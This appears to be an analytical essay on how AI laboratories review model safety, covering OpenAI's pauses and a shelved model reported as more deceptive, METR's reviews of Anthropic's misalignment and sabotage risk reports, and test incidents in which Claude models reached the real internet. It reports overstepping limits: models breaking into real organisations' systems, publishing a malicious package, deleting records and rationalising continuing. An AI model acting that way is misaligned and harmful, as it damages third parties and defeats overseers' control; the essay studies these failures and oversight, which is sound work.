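OpenAI paused AI work at least twice in 2026. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it paused some work by frontier models in its research clusters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI then assessed each workload before letting it resume. This is management by consent, because work stayed paused until somebody approved it. OpenAI's new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune (2026). Then,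 from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

During that second pause, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

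These decisions are hard to reconcile with the claim that safety review at the laboratories is already a formality. The shelved release is stronger evidence than the pause. Even a weak reviewer would probably demand a pause after a model had reached the internet, because something had visibly gone wrong. But with GPT-6.1 Astra, tests revealed the problem before release, and OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell the following month.

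Still, stopping set OpenAI back only modestly. The September pause lasted about eleven days, and the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to the argument from competition, review will give way when it sets a company back severely, and a delay of a few weeks doesn't test that. One refusal also doesn't show how often reviewers catch serious faults, since outsiders don't know how many models with such faults they have passed.

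OpenAI's earlier rules suggest how competition could weaken a refusal to release a model. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company said it would consider releasing a model it judged to pose a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The rule has some logic, because withholding a model protects people less when they can get the same abilities elsewhere. But if every laboratory adopted it, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework. Whether the new version keeps this exception would be better evidence of the reviewers' power than the speed of the halt system.

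It is also unclear how independent the reviewers are. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the company had divided the team's work among existing groups. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team and says that the research leaders for each kind of risk report to Jain. This arrangement can work well because specialists understand the models better than a separate office would, but reviewers may also have to judge the work of close colleagues who are waiting to launch.

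### An outside review that accepted the conclusion but not the evidence

Outsiders have examined Anthropic's safety arguments more closely, beginning with a trial run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

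METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR, which had access to non-public material, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. When it published the review in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. An outside reviewer could therefore get a safety argument changed, but only after the model had been in use for some time.

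In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. METR reviewed the new estimate in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

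METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. A reviewer who approves a model because it is too weak to do much harm has to reassess each stronger model. If safeguards improve more slowly than models, she will eventually reach one she can't approve on those grounds. Competition will be strongest then because the model will be valuable.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which makes a good result less reassuring. As an invented example, if one new model in ten is dangerous and a safe model passes the company's tests 95% of the time, the value of a pass depends on how often dangerous models also pass. If they pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If they pass 70% of the time, it lowers the chance only to about 8%. The reviewer can't tell from the pass which case applies,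 and the laboratory can't easily find out, because a convincing kit of dangerous models would be much harder to assemble than a kit of defective vials.

Some of the laboratories' employees share these doubts. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that many people at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones, and in internal tests those models have been hard to contain or control. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. "Many" is imprecise, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But these people know the models better than METR does, and METR's main reassurance, that the models it assessed were limited, applies less to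 stronger ones.

The doubts partly support and partly weaken the argument from competition. Employees who notice a danger and talk about it clearly still have the knowledge to judge the machines, but it is less clear whether they have leverage. They have been debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic is right, particularly if the model would help build its successor. Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold back, and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. The real test will come if one of them refuses to release a very strong model and a rival releases its own.

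### A test environment left open to the internet

Reviewers rely on tests whose limits somebody has to set correctly. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment, which a third party had built, and the model could reach the open internet.

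| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library; 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Confused a real company with a fictional target of the same name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
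| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task |

Whoever configured the environment was a limit-setter. The error affected repeated runs before anybody noticed, like a missing rule in Hong Kong's scheduling engine. The instructions also omitted a second limit, on which systems the model was allowed to attack. The test's designers may have thought this unnecessary on a closed network.

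Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally restrict what its released models can do in cybersecurity, which is standard for tests meant to measure a model's full abilities. This left the supposedly closed network as the only barrier between the model and real companies, and the network turned out to be open. Uber made a similar choice in Tempe when it turned off the Volvo's own braking system and relied on the driver.

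The misconfiguration was only part of the cause. In July, when Anthropic published its first account of three of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing. It regretted having relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

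Anthropic reached the new view partly by rerunning the models from midway through the incidents with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. A sentence defining the permitted targets might therefore have prevented some of the harm in Opus 4.7's case, but would have protected less reliably against Mythos 5.

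Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions. Better boundaries alone would not have prevented this incident. Anthropic believes its own four incidents would not have happened on a properly isolated network, but it also says a model should behave acceptably when other protections fail.

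People were slow to find out what had happened. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a system like OpenAI's, which can stop a model within 35 seconds, would have been fast enough if someone had known to use it. Anthropic identified the first three incidents later, by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of a model's actions, and found the fourth in August, seven months after it took place. The first three incidents involved six runs, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of coming across any of the six.

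The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person working full time would have needed about 80 years to review them at one minute each. The search found no further cases of similar severity. Kulveit and colleagues had predicted that any human review of such complex systems might itself depend on AI, as it did here. Using AI was the only practical way to search so many records, but people still had to decide what to look for, and they need a way to check what the AI reviewer overlooks.

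Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no solution within its permitted scope, but Anthropic has since added one. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved harmfully roughly 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell how they would behave on the real internet.

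Anthropic has set new requirements for outside partners who test its unreleased models without safeguards, and it has strengthened its monitoring. It has also asked METR to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information.
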